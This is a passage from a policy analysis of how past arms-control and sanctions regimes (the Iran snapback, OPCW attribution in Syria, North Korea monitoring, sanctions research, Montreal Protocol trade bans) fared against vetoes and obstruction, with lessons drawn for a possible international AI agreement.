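| 4 February 2006 | IAEA Board | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27–3, 5 |
| 31 July 2006 | Security Council | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment (Resolution 1696) | 14–1, 0 |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council | Imposed the first sanctions (Resolution 1737) | 15–0, 0 |
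| 14 July 2015 | Iran, six powers and the EU | Agreed limits on Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief | |
| 20 July 2015 | Security Council | Endorsed the deal and created snapback (Resolution 2231) | 15–0, 0 |
| 8 May 2018 | United States | Left the deal | |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Found Iran in non-compliance again | 19–3, 11 |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel | Began bombing Iran; the US joined nine days later | |
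| 28 August 2025 | France, Germany and the UK | Started the snapback procedure | |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Failed to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief | 4–9, 2 |
| 27 September 2025 | Automatic | UN sanctions returned | |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3, 8 |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China | Vetoed renewal of the sanctions experts' mandate | 11–2, 2 |

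The first sanctions came four years and four months after Natanz was revealed. The veto caused little of this delay. The Board had spent three years investigating and negotiating before it made any finding. Russia and China abstained on that finding in 2005, then voted for the referral, the order to suspend enrichment and the sanctions.

The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile to 300 kg of uranium compound. American officials estimated that if Iran began to violate these limits, it would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This period, known as the breakout time, had been two or three months before the deal. The deal also set a deadline for inspections of suspicious sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had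 seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. The 24-day limit suited uranium, because its traces are hard to scrub from a building, but it would be long enough for an AI developer to delete the records of a training run, which could take only an afternoon.

Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the US left the deal and began restoring its own sanctions. It then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60%.

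The finding of June 2025 concerned older conduct. Inspectors had found uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran had not explained them after years of questions. The Board could have reported Iran to the Council at the same meeting, but it did so almost 15 months later, in a separate resolution (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its attackers. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, rejected the charge, telling reporters that nobody could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (The National, 2025). Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the vote. Even so, the sequence gives other governments reason to fear that a finding against them could be used as a pretext for attack.

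### How snapback reverses the veto

A deadlock in the Security Council normally means no sanctions, but the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal reversed this. Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier UN sanctions but allowed any participant in the deal to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions would automatically return.

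Continuing Iran's sanctions relief required nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so any permanent member that wanted sanctions could block it. France, Germany and the UK sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

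Even an automatic penalty depends on governments accepting that it was validly triggered. The US had tried the same procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council's president declined to act, and almost every government went on treating the sanctions as lifted.

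Russia, China and Iran dispute the use of snapback in 2025 on several grounds. The JCPOA has its own dispute procedure, in which a complaint passes through the joint commission, the foreign ministers and possibly an advisory board before it reaches the Council. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that Russia's ambassador said the three European governments had not followed this procedure. The British ambassador replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification by a participant. The resolution's wording supports her, because it states that the Council intends to take account of any opinion from the advisory board but does not make the procedure a condition of the vote. The Europeans also say they opened the procedure in January 2020.

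Russia's better argument is that the Europeans were breaking the deal themselves. They kept some sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023, on the grounds that Iran was already far beyond its own limits. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. But applying that principle strictly would make snapback nearly useless, because both sides in such disputes have usually broken some of their obligations.

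The remaining objection is that Resolution 2231 has expired. It was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had returned by then. The old resolutions continue indefinitely if the snapback was valid, but everything lapsed in October if it was not. Iran, China and Russia took the second view in a joint letter to the Council, described by Rudaw. Iran has kept to this position, arguing in a letter of 2 December 2026 (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*) that the Secretary-General no longer had authority even to report on the resolution.

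Nobody has settled the dispute. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not be binding. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* reports that UN staff have treated the snapback as valid and restored the sanctions list.

### What the Council has done since the sanctions returned

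The restored measures include asset freezes, restrictions on arms deals and limits on Iran's missile programme, and they legally bind every UN member. France, the UK, the US and several Arab and European governments called on all states to apply them at a Council meeting in June 2026, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Russia and China say there are no sanctions to apply. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). If that is true, a permanent member was ignoring the sanctions within months of their return.

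Snapback restored the sanctions, but the Council still had to appoint people to the bodies meant to monitor them. A panel of independent experts had reported on violations before 2015. Its mandate returned in 2025, but the Council has to agree on appointments by consensus, and for a year it appointed nobody, as UNN's *Russia and China ended the UN mandate for independent monitoring* explains. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. Extending it required an ordinary resolution, and Russia and China vetoed the US draft on 17 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation as saying that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. Waltz has since promised a panel outside the Council that other countries could join, but he did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's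 *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

The veto came eight days after the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral, and Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that it had no legal basis. They could not block it because no Board member has a veto.

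Grossi briefed the Council on the referral on 27 October. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, but the Council adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, as News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported. The experts' mandate had failed in September with the same vote count. No member can veto a procedural decision such as adopting an agenda, so Russia and China could not prevent a debate about Iran, although they could end the monitoring of the sanctions. As of early December, the referral had led to no reported Council measures against Iran.

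The Council did act on Iran in 2026, when it adopted Resolution 2817 on the war that the US and Israel had begun that February. Iran rejected the resolution as one-sided because it did not name the US and Israel as the aggressors, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*. The US could have vetoed any resolution that named them as the aggressors.

An AI agreement could use a version of snapback. The Council would approve penalties when the agreement took effect but suspend them. Once someone triggered them against a violator, they would apply unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could veto them. But every permanent member would first have to let the resolution pass, and the US and China would know they might become its targets. The Iranian case also suggests that drafters should say who may trigger the penalties,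 appoint someone to rule on disputes about the trigger, and give the monitors a mandate that does not expire. Otherwise a permanent member that cannot veto the penalties can still weaken them by withholding its cooperation.

### What referral and sanctions achieved

The 2006 referral gave the Council a legal basis for demands that went beyond the NPT, which does not prohibit enrichment for peaceful purposes. Resolution 1696 made suspension of enrichment compulsory, and Resolution 1737 and three later sanctions resolutions restricted Iran's purchases of nuclear and missile technology. But Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost the access the Protocol had given them just as the Council began to apply pressure.

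The UN sanctions did not stop enrichment. Iran was running a single group of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by the time of the 2015 deal. UN restrictions probably made parts more expensive and harder to find, but US and EU measures hurt Iran most, cutting its oil sales and its access to banks in 2012. Serious talks followed, partly because of this economic pressure. The US had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and in 2013 Iranians elected a president who wanted a deal, so it is hard to say how much the UN sanctions contributed. At the least, they gave other governments a legal reason to go along with the American and European measures, and gave Iran something to gain by accepting limits.

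The deal achieved more than sanctions alone had. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The deal's success depended on sanctions relief as much as on pressure. When the US withdrew that relief in 2018, while Iran was still complying, Iran had less reason to keep to the limits.

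The referral of 2026 has so far had much less effect. Western governments already considered Iran to be under UN sanctions, so the referral could at most offer them new measures, which Russia and China would veto. The resolution's sponsors defended it as a signal. The US ambassador to the IAEA said it was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional", the Arms Control Association reported. Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, the US, the UK, France and Germany again accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

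### What inspectors lost after the strikes

Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. It estimates that Iran then held 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the Agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. They also led the IAEA to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, which ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Iran then suspended cooperation and passed a law that put inspectors' access under the control of its Supreme National Security Council.

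Inspectors regained access in stages, then lost much of it. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the strikes had not touched (IAEA, 2025). That month the Board voted to demand information about the uranium and the bombed sites, and Iran said that the vote had nullified the Cairo agreement, according to Iran International. War broke out again on 28 February 2026. In July the UN's political chief told the Security Council that the IAEA had reported no field inspections under Iran's safeguards agreement (DiCarlo, 2026). By November 2026 the only site open to inspectors was the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

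Iran's ambassador said in September that continuing military operations made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. His safety concern was reasonable, since the US had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that same week. But it does not explain why Iran has also refused to say where its uranium is, which it could do in writing without a visit from inspectors. Grossi told the Council in October that a state cannot suspend its legal obligations on its own.

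He also said the IAEA had seen no sign from a distance that anyone was repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants, though "nothing replaces access", as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported. In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then its inspectors had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the Agency aims to detect a loss within about one month. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it does not know how much survived the bombing. Satellites can show whether anyone is clearing a tunnel entrance, but they cannot count the canisters inside, which are each about the size of a diver's air tank.

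## Syria and North Korea: replacing UN monitors after a veto

Russia had already used its veto to end UN monitoring bodies before it blocked the Iran sanctions experts in September 2026. In 2017 it shut down a joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 it closed the panel that tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea. Both times other governments resumed the work outside the Security Council. For Syria they could use the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had its own treaty, inspectors and voting rules. No such organisation monitored the sanctions on North Korea, so eleven governments set up a team of their own.

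### How the OPCW reaches decisions

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. All 193 member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 of them serve two-year terms on the Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General carries out inspections and reports the facts.

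No state has a veto in either body. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance. The Conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, it waits 24 hours and can then decide by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast for or against.

The treaty is less clear about who decides whether a state has complied. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

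Article XII of the Convention sets out how the Conference can respond to non-compliance. If a state misses a deadline for correcting a problem, the Conference can suspend its rights as a member. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, which members may ignore. It must bring cases of "particular gravity" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but it decides which cases are that grave.

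### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land, and a technical annex gives it up to 108 hours after they land to let them into the site. The state may cover equipment or switch off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors could be inside about five days after the warning, compared with 24 days under the 2015 Iran deal.

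Drafters of AI treaties have borrowed this procedure, but no state has ever used it. The accusing state has to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it and demand an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some violations, but nobody knows whether a state with something to hide would admit inspectors within five days.

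### The joint investigation in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. By some counts, the attack killed more than 1,400 people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Foreign ships had carried them away by mid-2014. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council promised Chapter VII measures if Syria broke its obligations, but imposing them would take a further vote.

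Attacks followed with chlorine, which states need not declare because it has so many ordinary uses. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that an attack had taken place, but had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the attackers. The Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the armed group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas.

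| Date | Who voted | Decision | Votes for–against, abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council | Created the Joint Investigative Mechanism | 15–0, 0 |
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over chemical attacks, vetoed by Russia and China | 9–3, 3 |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | One-year renewal of the Mechanism, vetoed by Russia | 11–2, 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Second attempt at renewal, vetoed by Russia | 11–2, 2 |
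| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | 30-day extension, vetoed by Russia | 12–2, 1 |
| 10 April 2018 | Security Council | New investigative body, vetoed by Russia | 12–2, 1 |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators | 82–24 |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration | 29–3, 9 |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspended Syria's voting rights | 87–15, 34 |
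| 9 July 2026 | OPCW Executive Council | Restored Syria's rights | Consensus |

The February 2017 veto blocked the measures that the Security Council had promised in Resolution 2118. So even while the Mechanism was operating, naming the attacker did not lead to UN sanctions.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on witnesses and samples from an area that Assad's opponents controlled. This was a real weakness, though the investigators had stayed away because the town was dangerous. Russia's own draft resolution, which would have extended the Mechanism but made it reconsider its conclusions, won only four votes.

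On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. On 10 April, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new investigative body. On 14 April, the US, the UK and France bombed three Syrian sites, again without the Security Council's authorization.

### Attribution moves to The Hague

The UK then asked for a special session of the OPCW Conference, where Russia had a vote but no veto. The UK proposed that the Secretariat should identify the perpetrators. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the OPCW would have to amend its treaty first. The majority relied on the Conference's existing power to review compliance. The majority's reading seems better, because the Conference could hardly suspend a violator's rights if it had no way to establish who the violator was. But the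 decision badly weakened the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus. Trapp warned the following year that the dispute over attribution could have lasting consequences for the organisation. By then, opponents of the new work had voted against the OPCW's budget.

The Secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, 19 months after the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on two days and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital, injuring at least 30 people (Al-Bab, 2020). In later reports, it blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea. By January 2026 the team had published five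 reports on seven attacks.

The Kafr Zeita report, published by the OPCW (2026), shows how the team works. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and used corrosion inside the cylinder to test whether someone might have staged the scene. Its standard is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than proof in a criminal court. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and it cannot make a finding of non-compliance, which is up to the OPCW's member states.

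After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, writes in the commentary *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the Conference took away Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Russia, China and Iran voted against the decision. Syria remained a member and was still bound by all its obligations.

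The OPCW had never punished a member this way before, and it acted four years after the attacks on Ltamenah. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic but also a political signal. The penalty did not change the Assad government's conduct. Syria had already dismissed the team's report on Saraqib as "fabricated", and it kept the investigators out for as long as Assad ruled. In 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members restrict exports to Syria of chemicals and equipment useful for making weapons, but each government decided for itself whether to comply.

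### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative at the OPCW put the number above 70 and said that Syria had also recovered ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In August the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. By November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old programme, Asharq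 Al-Awsat reported.

These discoveries confirm the OPCW's long-standing judgement that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They also show how much its inspectors could not find while the government obstructed them. The inspectors gained access because the government changed, and the OPCW's penalties played no obvious part in that change.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing everything the Executive Council had demanded. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference instead allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. By the end of June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised were still open, Abdulghany writes. The Executive Council restored the rights in July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors.

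Relaxing the condition for lifting the suspension makes the next suspension a little less credible. But keeping it would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrets, some of which it may never be able to explain. The embargo on Iraq had already shown that a penalty stops encouraging compliance when the target doubts that complying will end it.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

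North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA safeguards until 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors' samples suggested several batches over several years, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council.

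China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. The US negotiated directly instead. North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of notice left, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the US accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of its notice remained. The IAEA Board referred the case again in February, but the Security Council took no action.

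North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions under Chapter VII, thirteen and a half years after the country was first referred to it. No permanent member had vetoed a resolution on North Korea in that time. China's opposition was enough to keep sanctions from coming to a vote, and for much of the period the US preferred negotiation.

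The Security Council adopted nine more resolutions on North Korea by the end of 2017, banning most of its exports and capping its oil imports. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests over the same years and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017, according to the MSMT, the eleven-government team that now monitors the sanctions. The sanctions made the weapons programme more expensive but did not stop it. However, the Council could still bind North Korea after it left the NPT, which a separate treaty body could not have done.

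### From the Panel of Experts to the eleven-state team

In 2009 the Security Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel's eight members included a national of each permanent member of the Council, and it reported twice a year. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen Council members voted for it and China abstained. Russia said that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. Other governments accused Russia of hiding its own purchases of North Korean arms, which the panel was investigating.

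The sanctions themselves remained in force because they have no end date, and any permanent member can veto their removal. The Security Council still has a committee to oversee them, but the committee depends on agreement among Council members, even for the choice of its chair. They had not yet appointed a chair for 2026 when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) appeared.

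In October 2024, less than six months after the panel closed, eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the UK and the US. They combine their own information with open sources and publish reports.

The first report, in May 2025, described North Korea sending arms and troops to Russia, and Russia sending back fuel and weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. In the second, on computer crime, the team found that October that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US later put the total for the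 year above $2 billion. An outside review, 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), rates the October report among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations.

The team's report of September 2026 covers workers whom North Korea sends abroad to earn money for the state. The Security Council had ordered all countries to send them home by the end of 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, with nearly all of the workers in China and Russia. The upper estimate is almost three times the lower one, which suggests that the team has to infer a lot. Some press reports gave only the figure of about 100,000. The report also estimates that the workers earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025,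 and describes a Russian scheme that disguises workers as students.

Governments have acted on this kind of evidence. In late October 2026 the eleven states and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These sanctions bind people and companies under the laws of the governments that adopted them, but they do not oblige China or Russia to send North Korean workers home.

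### Which tasks the replacements could take over

The OPCW took over more of the Security Council's work than the MSMT did. It investigated, named the attacker, made a decision against Syria under its own treaty and withdrew Syria's rights, all without a vote that Russia could veto. The MSMT gathers evidence and names violators, but it has no treaty under which to make a formal finding and no membership rights to suspend. The eleven governments seem to regard the MSMT as second best. In their joint statement of September 2026, reprinted as Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they urged the Security Council to bring back the Panel of Experts with its old structure.

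Neither replacement could impose sanctions that bind every country. The Security Council never sanctioned Syria over chemical weapons, and it has added no sanctions on North Korea since 2017. In May 2022, thirteen of its fifteen members voted for more sanctions on North Korea, but Russia and China vetoed them.

Neither replacement body could force its way into the country it monitored. North Korea had not admitted the UN panel either, so the MSMT lost little by working from outside. Much of what it tracks crosses borders, including ships, workers and stolen cryptocurrency. A similar team for AI could probably follow smuggled chips, but it would learn much less about what a government did with them in its own data centres.

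The OPCW was slower to start than the MSMT, even though it already had staff, laboratories and a budget. Its replacement for the Joint Investigative Mechanism published its first report nearly two and a half years after the mechanism ended, while the MSMT published its first report 13 months after the UN panel closed. An AI treaty could avoid such a gap by giving its inspectors the power to name violators from the start.

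### Are the replacements partisan?

North Korea has called the MSMT a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*) and a "political tool" with no right to investigate other countries (TRT World, *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*). The complaint has some substance, even though an accused government could be expected to object. The team's eleven members are the US and ten of its allies. They choose what to investigate and rely partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. American and British claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 rested on the same kind of evidence and were wrong.

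Defenders can answer that politics affected the UN panel too. Its experts worked by consensus, and China and Russia sometimes delayed or softened its reports. The MSMT says that it gave 35 countries advance notice of its 2026 findings and printed replies with substantial new information. The accused have also confirmed some of its claims. In April 2025, a month before the first report came out, Russia and North Korea both acknowledged that North Korean troops had fought for Russia. These are good reasons to take the team's evidence seriously, but none of this gives a doubtful government a way to challenge a finding or to take part when the members agree on it.

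The charge is harder to sustain against the OPCW. Russia, China and Iran are members, and they lost the votes on Syria under rules they accepted when they joined. The investigation team had staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, and one of its five reports blamed Assad's enemies.

Critics point to Douma, where two former OPCW inspectors disputed the fact-finding mission's conclusion that chlorine had been used. A leaked engineering assessment suggested that someone had placed the gas cylinders by hand. The identification team considered and rejected that possibility in its 2023 report, concluding that a Syrian helicopter had dropped them. The new Syrian government's cooperation does not settle such disputes by itself, since the government has its own reasons to blame Assad. The bombs and rockets that inspectors found in 2026 are stronger evidence, at least on whether Assad's government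 had hidden part of its arsenal.

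## Sanctions, trade restrictions and certification

The eleven governments that monitor the sanctions on North Korea can name violators, but they cannot make other countries stop trading with them. Any group of states can still refuse to trade with a violator without a Security Council vote. Researchers' estimates of how often such pressure works range from about one case in three to fewer than one in twenty.

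### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. They scored 204 observations because some cases had several targets, aims or phases. They gave each one two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. If a state got everything it wanted (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2), the product was 8, a failure for the sanctions. If it got part of what it wanted (3) and the sanctions made a modest contribution (3), the product was 9, a success. On this scale, sanctions succeeded in 34% of the observations.

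Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted five of the 40. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. In his view, force had settled 18 of the other 35 cases, the target had conceded nothing meaningful in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

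The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how much the count of successful sanctions depends on judgement. Hufbauer's team counts American economic pressure on Britain and France as a success, while Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet threat of nuclear attack. Many historians give more weight to the run on the pound, which the US refused to help stop. If they are right, Pape's count of successes is one too low. Pape's question was also narrower. He asked what sanctions can achieve without force, while Hufbauer's team asked whether they help. Kimberly Elliott, a member of that team, disputed Pape's recount, and he stood by it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

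The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied only UN sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or industries. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports the results. The group divided 23 sets of sanctions into 63 episodes, starting a new episode when the measures or their main purpose changed. It asked separately whether the sanctions had coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it (by raising its costs or forcing it to change its methods), or sent an effective signal about international norms.

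| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 cases, 1914–2000 | The sanctioning state got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target conceded, and nothing explains this better than sanctions | 4% |
| Biersteker | 63 episodes of UN sanctions, 1991–2014 | The sanctions coerced, constrained or sent an effective signal | 10%, 27% and 27% |

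The Consortium's figure for coercion is lower than Hufbauer's partly because the Security Council takes on harder cases. About 60% of the Council's sanctions episodes concerned armed conflicts. Hufbauer's sample includes many cases in which a large state wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and these succeeded about half the time. Dividing sanctions into episodes also lowers the rate. If a government holds out through three rounds of sanctions and gives in during the fourth, the Consortium records three failures and one success.

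A state that had broken an AI agreement would probably see backing down as giving up something vital. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions aimed at a major policy change succeeded 30% of the time, but only 9% of the time against autocracies and never against targets that were already hostile. There were only 33 such attempts, so these subgroups are small. In the median case, the sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. No coalition could have that advantage over the US or China, so the data offer little guidance on sanctions against either.

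The results for nuclear weapons look even worse. The Consortium found that UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea had failed to coerce, constrain or signal in any of seven episodes. This seems too harsh a judgment on the Iran sanctions, because the data end in 2014, a year before the nuclear deal, and Biersteker himself notes that many observers think the promise of sanctions relief played an important role in the negotiations.

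All three studies also leave out violations that never happened because a government expected to be punished. A treaty with penalties fixed in advance would rely mainly on this deterrent effect, but the evidence for it is thin. Hufbauer's team cites a statistical study in which sanctions against one side in a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that similar countries would start new conflicts over the next five years.

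### Trade bans and payments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a fixed trade penalty with payments to countries that complied. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its negotiators feared that CFC production would move to countries that stayed out, so they required every party to restrict trade with those countries.

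Under the current text of *Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, parties have had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties since 1 January 1990. The original version, also published by UNEP, also required them to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products. Parties later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-parties. A country outside the treaty therefore lost suppliers and customers, and lost more each time another country joined. A country that never signed could still avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the Protocol's limits.

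The parties also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In a 1993 decision listed by UNEP, they concluded that such a ban was not feasible. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board looks the same whatever the factory used to clean it. A ban on the products of a forbidden AI model would face the same difficulty, because a drug or an engine designed with the model's help would carry no trace of it.

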